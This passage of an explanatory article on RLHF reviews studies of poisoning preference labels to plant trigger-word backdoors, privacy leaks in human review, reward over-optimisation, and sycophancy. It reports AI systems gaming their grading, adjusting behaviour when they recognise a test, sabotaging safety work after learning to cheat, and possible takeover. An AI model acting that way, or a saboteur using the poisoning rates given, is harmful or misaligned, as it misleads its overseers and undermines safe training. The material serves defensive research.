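A vendor has access to a much larger share of the labels, and usually also runs the test items and keeps the records that would expose a problem. A contributor to a public preference dataset can affect every developer who downloads it. Users who vote on a chatbot's answers choose their own prompts and may have several accounts. An intruder with stolen passwords could do anything the account's owner can.

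An attacker's motives may be financial rather than political or violent. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who wants the model to write longer answers, because customers commonly pay by length.

### From the reward model to the finished model

Researchers study such sabotage as data poisoning, which means inserting bad training data to change how a model behaves. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested whether an annotator could plant a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests when a prompt contains a secret word. They altered part of Anthropic's public harmlessness data and trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on it.

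The reward model was easy to corrupt. Altering 0.5% of the conversations, or 212 of them, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 73.3% to 42.5% when the secret word was present. The finished model was harder to reach:

| Conversations altered | Reward model accuracy without the secret word | Reward model accuracy with it | Backdoor works in the finished model |
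|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | Not in the standard run |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

Without the secret word, the corrupted reward models did as well as the clean one, so an ordinary accuracy test would find nothing wrong.

Rando and Tramèr note that the attacker can mislabel answers while the reward model is learning, but can't choose or label the answers the policy produces later. They also suspect RLHF tolerates some sabotage because it already has to cope with annotators who disagree. The share of sabotaged labels needed to corrupt the finished model fell to 3% when they trained the policy for twice as long or confined the attack to one topic. At these rates, one annotator in a pool of 40 could corrupt the reward model, and two working together could corrupt the finished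 model.

Wang and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern. They altered 5% of the labels in another safety dataset, choosing the ones that would best promote long answers. The reward model changed only a little. It scored the longer answer higher in 50% of test pairs, up from 42%, and its accuracy on safety fell by one percentage point. Yet the finished model's answers grew from an average of 63 tokens to 86, and were longer than the clean model's on 73% of prompts. In a second experiment with the same share of altered labels, exclamation marks appeared in 76% of answers, up from less than 2%.

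The difference probably comes from the starting model. Any model can write a slightly longer answer to any prompt, but a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests seldom produces the answers that a backdoor depends on, so training has few of them to reinforce. A developer who measures only the reward model could therefore overestimate the danger of a backdoor and underestimate that of a bias in style.

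### Poisoning two stages at once

An attacker can strengthen an attack on preference labels by also altering the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested attacks on each stage separately and then on both together, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. Altering 2% of the refusal examples, about 90 of the 24,500 training examples, planted a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but preference training on clean labels then reduced its success almost to zero. Altering 5% of the preference labels after fine-tuning on clean examples also achieved very little under the usual reinforcement learning, but altering both the examples and the labels produced a working backdoor.

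A security team that tests each stage alone would pass both, a problem called the "single-attacker illusion." Clean preference training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

Sanderson and colleagues' result for preference labels alone seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's, in which altering 5% of the data was enough. This may be because Rando and Tramèr also used their altered data in supervised fine-tuning for simplicity, although they say the attack works without this. The teams also measured success differently, with Rando and Tramèr using scores from a clean reward model and Sanderson and colleagues reading the answers.

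### Direct preference optimisation

Most of the evidence suggests that direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, is easier to poison. Sanderson and colleagues tested a model of 1.7 billion parameters and found that altering 2% of the preference labels was enough to create a backdoor that always worked. Altering 1% was nearly as effective when they also altered about 22 supervised fine-tuning examples. An annotator in a pool of 40 supplies 2.5% of the labels on average, which is more than either attack used.

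Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that which labels an attacker alters matters as much as how many. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a model with 0.5% of its labels altered scored 3.42 when the attacker picked the most influential comparisons and 2.26 when the attacker picked at random. An attacker picking at random had to alter about eight times as many labels to do the same damage. More optimisation pressure also made the attack more effective.

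These figures all concern backdoors. When Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make a model harmful on every prompt, without a trigger, they had to alter about a quarter of the labels, even when they chose them well. In such an attack, the false labels conflict with honest labels on ordinary prompts. A backdoor avoids this conflict because no honest annotator has used the secret trigger word.

Attack success rates vary considerably with the model and the attacker's goal. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make models express hostility to AI whenever the subject came up. It reports that with 10% of the pairs altered, the attack succeeded on 30% of prompts for one model and only 7% for another. A developer therefore can't assume that a percentage of altered pairs found safe for one model is safe for a different one.

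### Votes from users

A chatbot user can steer a conversation and then vote on the model's answers, but can't write the answers in the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated users who got a model to state a falsehood some of the time and gave it a thumbs-up whenever it did. They then trained models of about 7 billion parameters on a mix of these votes and ordinary feedback.

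When 200 of 2,000 training examples were malicious, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not reveal the change.

Even when 100 malicious examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share, because votes on unrelated subjects do not contradict the malicious ones. If so, a company with a billion users gets little protection from its size alone.

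The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It wrote insecure code in 60% of solutions, but repeated the false facts in only 16% of answers even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious. The main experiments used a training method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. With direct preference optimisation instead, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. These effects are several times smaller than the main ones, although Hillel and colleagues call them "comparable".

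### How realistic the experiments are

The researchers gave their attackers large advantages. Rando and Tramèr assume that the same person writes a prompt and labels the answers, that the developer reuses those prompts in reinforcement learning, and that nobody checks for hostile labels. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the whole dataset. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that the attacker can also train a clean copy of the model to find the most influential comparisons. Those comparisons differed between models, and the top 0.5% overlapped by at most 22%, so practising on an open model would help only a little against a closed one.

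The models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters, and commercial developers may have filters that outsiders can't test. But attackers may improve. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that an attacker can sometimes get the same reward model with fewer altered labels. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier work in which 0.3% was enough to manipulate a model and evade conventional defences.

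In all of these studies, the researchers staged the attack themselves. The contractor who spoke to Cox really did mislabel data deliberately, but the account does not show that this changed any model. A successful backdoor would be hard to find because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. The lack of a confirmed case in this research is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

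### Project Lily

Labelling also requires a developer to show many people its data, some of which is private. In OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT. These conversations can include intimate details, as Cox pointed out in September 2026, because people use the chatbot as a therapist or a friend.

The contractors do not see usernames. However, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they may see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates past uses and where the person may live. OpenAI first runs the text through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. In its description of the filter, OpenAI warns that it can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when context is limited. OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details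 can get through.

Even a filter that removes 99% of identifying details can leave many in a large dataset. If one conversation in ten contains such a detail, about 1,000 out of a million conversations will still identify someone after filtering. A filter that looks for names and addresses may also miss a rare illness, a small employer and a recent divorce, which together could identify a person to anyone who knows them.

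Cox saw some of the real prompts, along with internal documents. The leak served the public by revealing a practice that most users probably did not know about. It also shows that conversations can leave the review system without hacking.

OpenAI did not answer before publication when asked where it told users that people might read their chats, and afterwards it pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, but only for users who have switched the setting on, and said that it removes account identifiers first. An opt-in gives users a real choice, but it may also make the sample less representative, because people with the most sensitive conversations are presumably the least likely to agree.

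### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026, hackers reached the systems of Mercor, whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. A group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in the library that collected passwords and access keys from the computers that ran it. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

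How much the hackers took is less certain. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples, which appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Citing the hackers' claims and court filings, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists about 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and some three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Mercor later confirmed in a public notice that the incident had compromised sensitive personal data, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. In a letter to people affected, Mercor offered two years of free credit monitoring.

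The breach may also have exposed how Mercor's clients select data and instruct annotators, though this remains unconfirmed. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

Contractors began suing within days. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports at least seven proposed class actions. The claims include negligence and breach of privacy, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. Plaintiffs also accuse Mercor of monitoring contractors' computers, sharing the results with clients and using recorded job interviews to train AI, according to a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor strongly disputes the claims, which it calls speculative.

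The accounts of the breach describe stolen data, not altered labels, but theft can make later sabotage easier. Wang and colleagues had to assume that their attacker could read the whole preference dataset, and a breach at a vendor could give an attacker that access. Leaked guidelines and test items would also help a dishonest annotator look careful.

### Limiting what one person can change

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write each prompt and another rank the answers. Suppose two people in a pool of 40 conspire, and each writes 2.5% of the prompts. If they label their own prompts, they can corrupt 5% of the data. If the developer instead assigns each prompt at random to one of the other 39 annotators, the accomplice receives only one in 39 of them, and the corrupted share falls to about 0.13%. This adds little work, although the second annotator needs time to read an unfamiliar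 conversation.

Assigning the same item to several annotators also limits the damage a saboteur can do. A majority vote of three independent annotators, each 80% accurate, is right 89.6% of the time. If one of the three always chooses wrongly, that falls to 64%, because the majority is right only when both of the others are. If the saboteur were the only annotator, every label would be wrong.

Overlap is less useful for identifying the saboteur. If honest annotators agree with each other on 75% of comparisons, someone who reverses every choice agrees with them on only 25% and is easy to spot. Someone who reverses one label in 20 still agrees with them on 72.5%. With 100 overlapping comparisons, chance alone can shift an annotator's agreement by about four points, enough to hide the difference.

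Limiting the share of labels each person can supply works even against someone nobody suspects. With a limit of 0.5%, ten people would have to conspire to control 5% of the labels. However, the developer would need at least 200 annotators, which rules out the small, closely supervised team that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The limit should also apply within each subject, because a person who supplies 0.5% of all labels could still supply most of those about one medicine.

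Limiting the feedback from each user account does little if one person can open 50 accounts. Checking identities would help, but the company would then have to store identity documents, like those that the hackers claim to have taken from Mercor. A less intrusive rule would be to ignore votes on a factual claim unless they come from many long-standing accounts, and check the claim before training on it. The check is needed because votes can show that people like an answer but are poor evidence that a company exists or a share price fell.

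### Tracing and filtering suspect labels

A provenance record lists, for each label, who wrote the prompt, who compared the answers, which vendor employed them, when they did the work and who later changed the entry. The record does not prevent sabotage, but it lets a developer that catches a dishonest annotator remove everything that person contributed and retrain. Without it, the developer would have to discard the whole batch or keep the bad labels.

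Developers can also store a digital fingerprint of each batch, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Comparing fingerprints reveals tampering after delivery, for example by an intruder, but it does not detect labels that were already false when the annotator submitted them.

Outlier detection looks for labels that don't fit the rest. Wang and colleagues tried a basic version against their own attack, removing the 5% of examples that the reward model fit worst. The share of prompts with longer answers fell only from 73% to 65%, so most of the attack's effect remained. The share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, apparently because the filter removed useful safety labels along with some of the false ones.

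It is hard to filter out sabotaged labels without also catching honest ones. A specialist who notices an error that everyone else missed will produce an unusual label, as will someone from a group with few members on the panel. Having people recheck the labels a filter flags is therefore safer than deleting them. The filter should also look for patterns across many labels, such as one annotator's choices reversing whenever a particular phrase appears. Searching for harmful prompts won't work, because harmlessness data contains many of them by design.

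### Training that tolerates altered labels

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) calculate how strongly a reversed label on each pair of answers could affect the model, instead of trying to find the altered labels. This potential effect depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one was preferred, so an attacker can't hide it by reversing the label. A developer who expects at most K reversed labels drops the K pairs with the greatest potential effect or gives them less weight.

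Suppose that there are 10,000 pairs and K is 250. The 250 most influential pairs have an average potential effect of 0.8, and the next pair has 0.5. The most that 250 reversed labels can shift the average push on the model is then:

- without the defence, 250 × 0.8 / 10,000 = 0.020
- after dropping the 250 pairs, 250 × 0.5 / 9,750 = 0.013

The defence cuts the worst case by about a third. But dropping 250 sound labels also changes the training, even if nobody has attacked. The paper's general limit on that change is (250 × 0.8 + 250 × 0.5) / 10,000 = 0.033, which is more than the attack could change an undefended model. The actual change may be much smaller, but the proof shows only that the total error stays bounded, not that dropping pairs is better than doing nothing.

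In their experiments, Yang and colleagues found that dropping pairs helped most when the attacker had targeted the influential ones. Giving those pairs less weight was a compromise that kept more of the data. The theory applies to a simplified class of models, and outside that class they ran only preliminary tests on small models. A developer also has to guess K, and guessing too low leaves more of the attack in place, while guessing too high wastes good labels.

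Such methods don't replace testing the finished model. Given the results of Sanderson and colleagues, this test should come after all the training stages. Comparing the model with its previous version can reveal a general bias, such as one toward longer answers or insecure code. The test will probably miss a backdoor unless the testers happen to try the trigger.

### Access, personal data and vendor audits

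Least-privilege access means giving each person and each program only the access the job requires. An annotator needs to see the current comparison, but not a searchable archive of conversations. A reviewer who checks labels doesn't need to be able to overwrite them without leaving a trace. If a program that connects to an AI service holds only a short-lived key for that service, malicious code inside it can steal much less than if the program also holds the password to the user database.

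Someone still has to read a conversation to judge the reply, so access limits can't make Project Lily private, but they can reduce what else contractors see about the user. A contractor who is rating tone rarely needs to know where the user may live, and OpenAI could hide the memory summary unless the reply depends on it. It could also delete conversations from the review system after a fixed period, and let contractors flag any that still contain personal details, so that it can find out what the filter missed.

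Removing personal data can lower the quality of labels. If a filter deletes a user's age and medication, the annotator may be unable to tell whether the medical advice is safe. Replacing the details with invented but similar ones preserves more meaning. For the most sensitive subjects, a developer could pay volunteers to write realistic conversations, although these would miss some of what real users ask.

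Annotators need protection as well. The key that links their pseudonyms to their real names belongs in a separate system from the labels. Vendors can delete identity documents and interview recordings once they have verified an annotator, so that hackers can't steal them later.

An audit of a vendor should cover both its labels and its security. The vendor should not control the test items or the relabelling, since a dishonest vendor could easily pass tests that it runs itself. Dividing the work among several vendors limits how much of the data any one of them can corrupt, but it also exposes private conversations and confidential guidelines to more companies. A developer might therefore send sensitive material to one closely inspected vendor and divide the rest among several.

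A security audit can check who has access, how long passwords last and how quickly the vendor installs new versions of outside software. It gives less protection against a sudden attack on a supplier. According to The Next Web, the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only about 40 minutes. An auditor who had inspected Mercor a month earlier would have found nothing wrong with LiteLLM, a widely used library, but could still have asked what an attacker could reach if it were compromised.

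## Training on the reward model without over-optimising it

Even with careful annotators and honest data, a reward model learns from a limited set of answers, most of them written by an early version of the policy. Many scoring rules fit the same labels. For example, if the longer of two answers about houseplants was usually more informative, a rule that rewards length fits the labels as well as a rule that rewards information. The two rules disagree about answers that are long but uninformative, which the annotators may never have seen.

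Training makes overrated answers common. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one answer in 1,000 and scores the rest correctly. On randomly chosen answers, it is 99.9% accurate. But if a developer samples 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes an overrated answer, and the developer will then keep an overrated one. Reinforcement learning has the same effect more gradually. If the mistake adds 3 points to an answer's score, the ideal policy at β = 5 multiplies the answer's odds by e¹⁵, or more than three million.

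### How quality rises and then falls

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many thousands of answers, but human judgements on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human annotators. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each, and used the gold model to score the resulting answers.

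They optimised by reinforcement learning and, separately, by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. The curves below fit the gold score well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

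| Method | Gold score | Peak at d = | Gain gone at d = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(a − b × d) | a / 2b | a / b |
| Reinforcement learning | d(a − b × ln d) | e^(a/b − 1) | e^(a/b) |

Best-of-n therefore loses its whole improvement at twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

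Random errors in the reward model's scores can't explain why the gold score falls. If true quality has a variance of 1 and the errors have a variance of 0.25, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6 points better, and one that scores 4 points above average is 3.2 points better. The gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and high scores for these answers no longer indicate high quality.

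With larger reward models, the gold score fell later and by less. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels improved results substantially, while training on the same labels four times did not help. A larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy.

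Because the gold model defined what counted as a good answer, this experiment does not measure the harm done when annotators approve bad answers. The policies were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

### How many labels a longer run needs

A developer about to start training would like to know how far a given set of labels can safely take the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simplified case in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve:

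average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, raising it further cannot raise the limit, and the policy risks over-optimisation.

Because of the logarithm, adding labels helps only slowly. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 would raise the useful distance only from 9.9 to 12.2, and the limit on the gain by 11%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The curve gives developers a sensible starting point, but they would still have to estimate p.

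Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, but it also over-optimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with ones written by people. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. Models with a weak penalty for moving away were often at their best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, and the largest held up better.

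Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the method's loose constraints. Each label fixes only the relative probability of two recorded answers, so training can shift probability towards answers that appear in no comparison. How well a model fitted the preference labels barely predicted the quality of its summaries. A developer who watches only the training statistics could therefore miss the decline.

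None of these three studies trained a policy with more than 7 billion parameters. The largest commercial models may tolerate more optimisation, but developers also train them for longer and on harder tasks.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-measured side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They then compared answers of similar length from before and after training to see how much of the rise in score came from factors other than length.

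| Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred | Average tokens, before and after | Share of score gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human annotators | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange, user votes | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, generated automatically | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The human annotators preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet training on their labels more than doubled the length of answers. Optimisation pressure is part of the reason. That preference amounts to a score gap of only 0.23, but the penalty Singhal and colleagues used corresponds to β = 25. If length were all that mattered, the optimal policy would multiply the longer answer's odds by about 300.

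The reward model also exaggerated the annotators' preference for longer answers. It learned little from most of the comparisons, and those it predicted confidently were mostly ones that the longer answer had won. Its confident errors usually favoured the longer answer too. Length is easier to learn than the qualities that made annotators choose a shorter answer.

Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since a longer answer can contain more information. But a developer who saw only the 58% could not have known how little of it depended on the reward model.

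Correcting for length worked unevenly, and even a successful correction can leave other shortcuts for the policy to exploit. Balancing the data so that long and short answers won equally often gave excellent results on Stack Exchange, where answers became shorter than before training and simulated annotators preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF. On WebGPT, the same correction left the reward model barely more accurate than chance. Subtracting points for length made training fail on two of the three datasets. Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction for direct preference optimisation did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

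### Less varied answers

For *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradicted one another, showed no real change. Early tests on longer answers to general instructions also showed no real change, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

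In exchange, RLHF made the models perform better on unfamiliar tasks, especially instructions with several steps. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for a customer-service chatbot, but it may not be for a tool that suggests plots to novelists.

The training objective causes some loss of variety because it favours whatever scores highest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators cause further loss by preferring text that feels familiar. In 6,874 pairs of answers that annotators had rated equally correct, the answer that a pretrained model found more probable tended to be rated more helpful. This is good evidence that annotators prefer typical text, though typical answers may also be clearer or better organised in ways that correctness ratings don't measure.

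Their model of the bias adds a term to the score, with a weight α for typicality:

r(x, y) = true quality + α × log π₀(y|x)

Putting this score into the ideal solution raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + αβ. Suppose that two jokes are equally funny, that the starting model produces one twice as often as the other, and that α is 0.5. The odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1 at β = 2 and to 64:1 at β = 10, where the less common joke almost disappears although no annotator disliked it. In one example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee produces the same one every time.

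Annotators' taste is one cause, but the post-training data and the training method also matter. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that traced one cliché of AI fiction, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. It also cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. Switching to AI feedback may not help much. Earlier studies found that AI judges favour predictable text, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes its taste when it judges other texts.

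When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, both quality and variety fell, and they do not explain why. A stronger penalty should have preserved variety, because it keeps the policy closer to a more varied starting model. Zhang and colleagues increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 by changing the prompt to ask for five answers with their probabilities instead of a single answer. This is easy to try, but it helps only users who know about it.

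### Overconfident answers

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that pretrained models are often well calibrated and may lose this calibration during RLHF. OpenAI found this loss of calibration in GPT-4 in 2023. It is unsurprising, because strong optimisation exaggerates a preference, as it did with the plant answers. The model's probabilities then reflect both how likely an answer is to be right and how hard the developer trained the model.

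Models also express more confidence in their answers after preference training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering multiple-choice questions. Preference-trained models gave mostly high ratings, while earlier versions of the same models used more of the scale. The researchers then attached random confidence ratings to existing answers. Reward models consistently preferred an answer with a high rating to the same answer with a low one, even when the answer was bad.

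The link to human labels is plausible but indirect. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators rate assertive answers more highly. But preference datasets seldom contain numerical confidence ratings, so the reward models must have learned the preference from something else, perhaps tone.

One of the two corrections that Leng and colleagues tested retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer with different ratings. High confidence wins if the answer is good, and low confidence wins if it is bad. The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each score during training:

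adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score without its confidence rating, the average is a running average, and confidence ranges from 0 to 1. An answer that claims 90% confidence gains 0.8 points if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below. On a set of school mathematics problems, retraining the reward model cut one model's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. Both methods rely on scores or labels to tell good answers from bad, so they would still encourage confidence in mistakes that annotators tend to miss.

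### Penalties and early stopping

The distance penalty is the standard defence against over-optimisation, but it may do little more than slow the policy's movement away from its starting point. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the gold score at any given distance stayed the same, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They caution that other training settings might give a different result.

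The penalty also gives only imprecise control over how far the policy moves from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty sometimes ended at quite different distances, so in some experiments they adjusted the penalty automatically to reach a chosen distance. Distance is also a crude measure of danger, because harmless changes of wording can move a policy a long way, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

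Early stopping takes little effort and works for any method, provided that the developer knows when to stop. The reward model's score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall, so the developer has to save copies of the policy during training and have people compare them. If a later copy wins 55% of 400 comparisons, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 60%. A few hundred comparisons are therefore enough to notice a large decline, but finding the exact peak takes many more.

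### Reward ensembles and fresh labels

A reward ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately. Suppose three of them score a familiar answer at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an unfamiliar one at 0.3, 3.0 and 4.5. The unfamiliar answer has the higher average, 2.6 against 2.0, but the disagreement suggests that at least one of its scores is unreliable. A cautious developer uses the lowest score, which favours the familiar answer. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles and similarly cautious scoring reduced over-optimisation. However, an ensemble will not flag a long, empty answer if all its models have learned from the same labels to reward length.

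Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because annotators judge the policy's current answers. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during training. For summaries of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the resulting policy in 71% of comparisons with one trained only on labels for the original model's answers. For simple changes of style, fresh labels made no difference.

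Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into k rounds, each with new labels, adds b × d × ln k to the final gold score. Four rounds would therefore add 1.39 × b × d, and doubling that benefit would take 16 rounds. They did not test the estimate's assumption that each round starts afresh with an equally good reward model. New labels can't correct a mistake that annotators keep making, but they are probably still the best use of a limited labelling budget on difficult tasks, since they cover the answers that the old reward model scores least reliably.

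### Checking the results with people

A final evaluation should use prompts not used in training and, ideally, different annotators. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people whose labels trained it, because the model may have learned their quirks. Pleasing their hired annotators was also not quite the same as doing what the researchers wanted, since the researchers agreed with one another on the best of four summaries about 60% of the time but with the annotators only 46%.

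It also helps to compare the trained model with a simple baseline. Annotators preferred that project's copied summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. The length-only reward on WebGPT likewise showed that an apparent success meant little.

Such tests come at the end, but some faults need to be caught much sooner. In the 2019 run ruined by reversed signs, the reward model worked but the code used it backwards, so neither an ensemble nor fresh labels would have helped. A graph of the number being optimised would probably have looked normal, because training was raising it. The text was fluent enough to pass a filter for gibberish, but anyone who had read ten samples would have seen the problem and stopped the run.

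A developer can automate part of this by keeping a short list of good and terrible answers and regularly scoring them with the live training code. If the terrible answers start to score higher than the good ones, the software halts the run.

### When models learn to game the grading

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other settings, including by sabotaging AI safety work. The study's rewards came from automatic checks, so the result applies to human labels only by analogy. A model that learns to win over annotators with padding or false confidence might also generalise to worse behaviour, but showing this would take a separate experiment.

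In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Part of his concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that systems can recognise a test and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

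The experiments on over-optimisation can't settle whether Christiano is right. They show that training for a score can lower quality, but padding answers is very different from planning to seize power. Gao and colleagues explicitly left out policies that can manipulate the reward model, and those are the policies Christiano worries about.

Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Anthropic has acknowledged the danger officially, in a September 2026 stock-market filing that warned of existential risks to humanity, according to a Guardian report that Wells links to. Such filings have to list serious risks, so the warning doesn't show how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is.

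According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

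## Finding and correcting a reward for agreeing with the user

An answer can win a comparison by being long or confident, whoever asked the question, but it can also win by agreeing with the person who asked. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user says or believes even when the user is wrong. Answer B to the question about the yellowing houseplant, which congratulated the user and recommended watering every day, is a mild case. Researchers have looked for this bias in preference labels, reward models and released products, so it is a good case for checking how much a slight preference among annotators can change a model.

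### What annotators reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often apologised. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Hesitantly suggesting a wrong answer could lower Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

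To see whether annotators had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's public data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a simple formula to the annotators' choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

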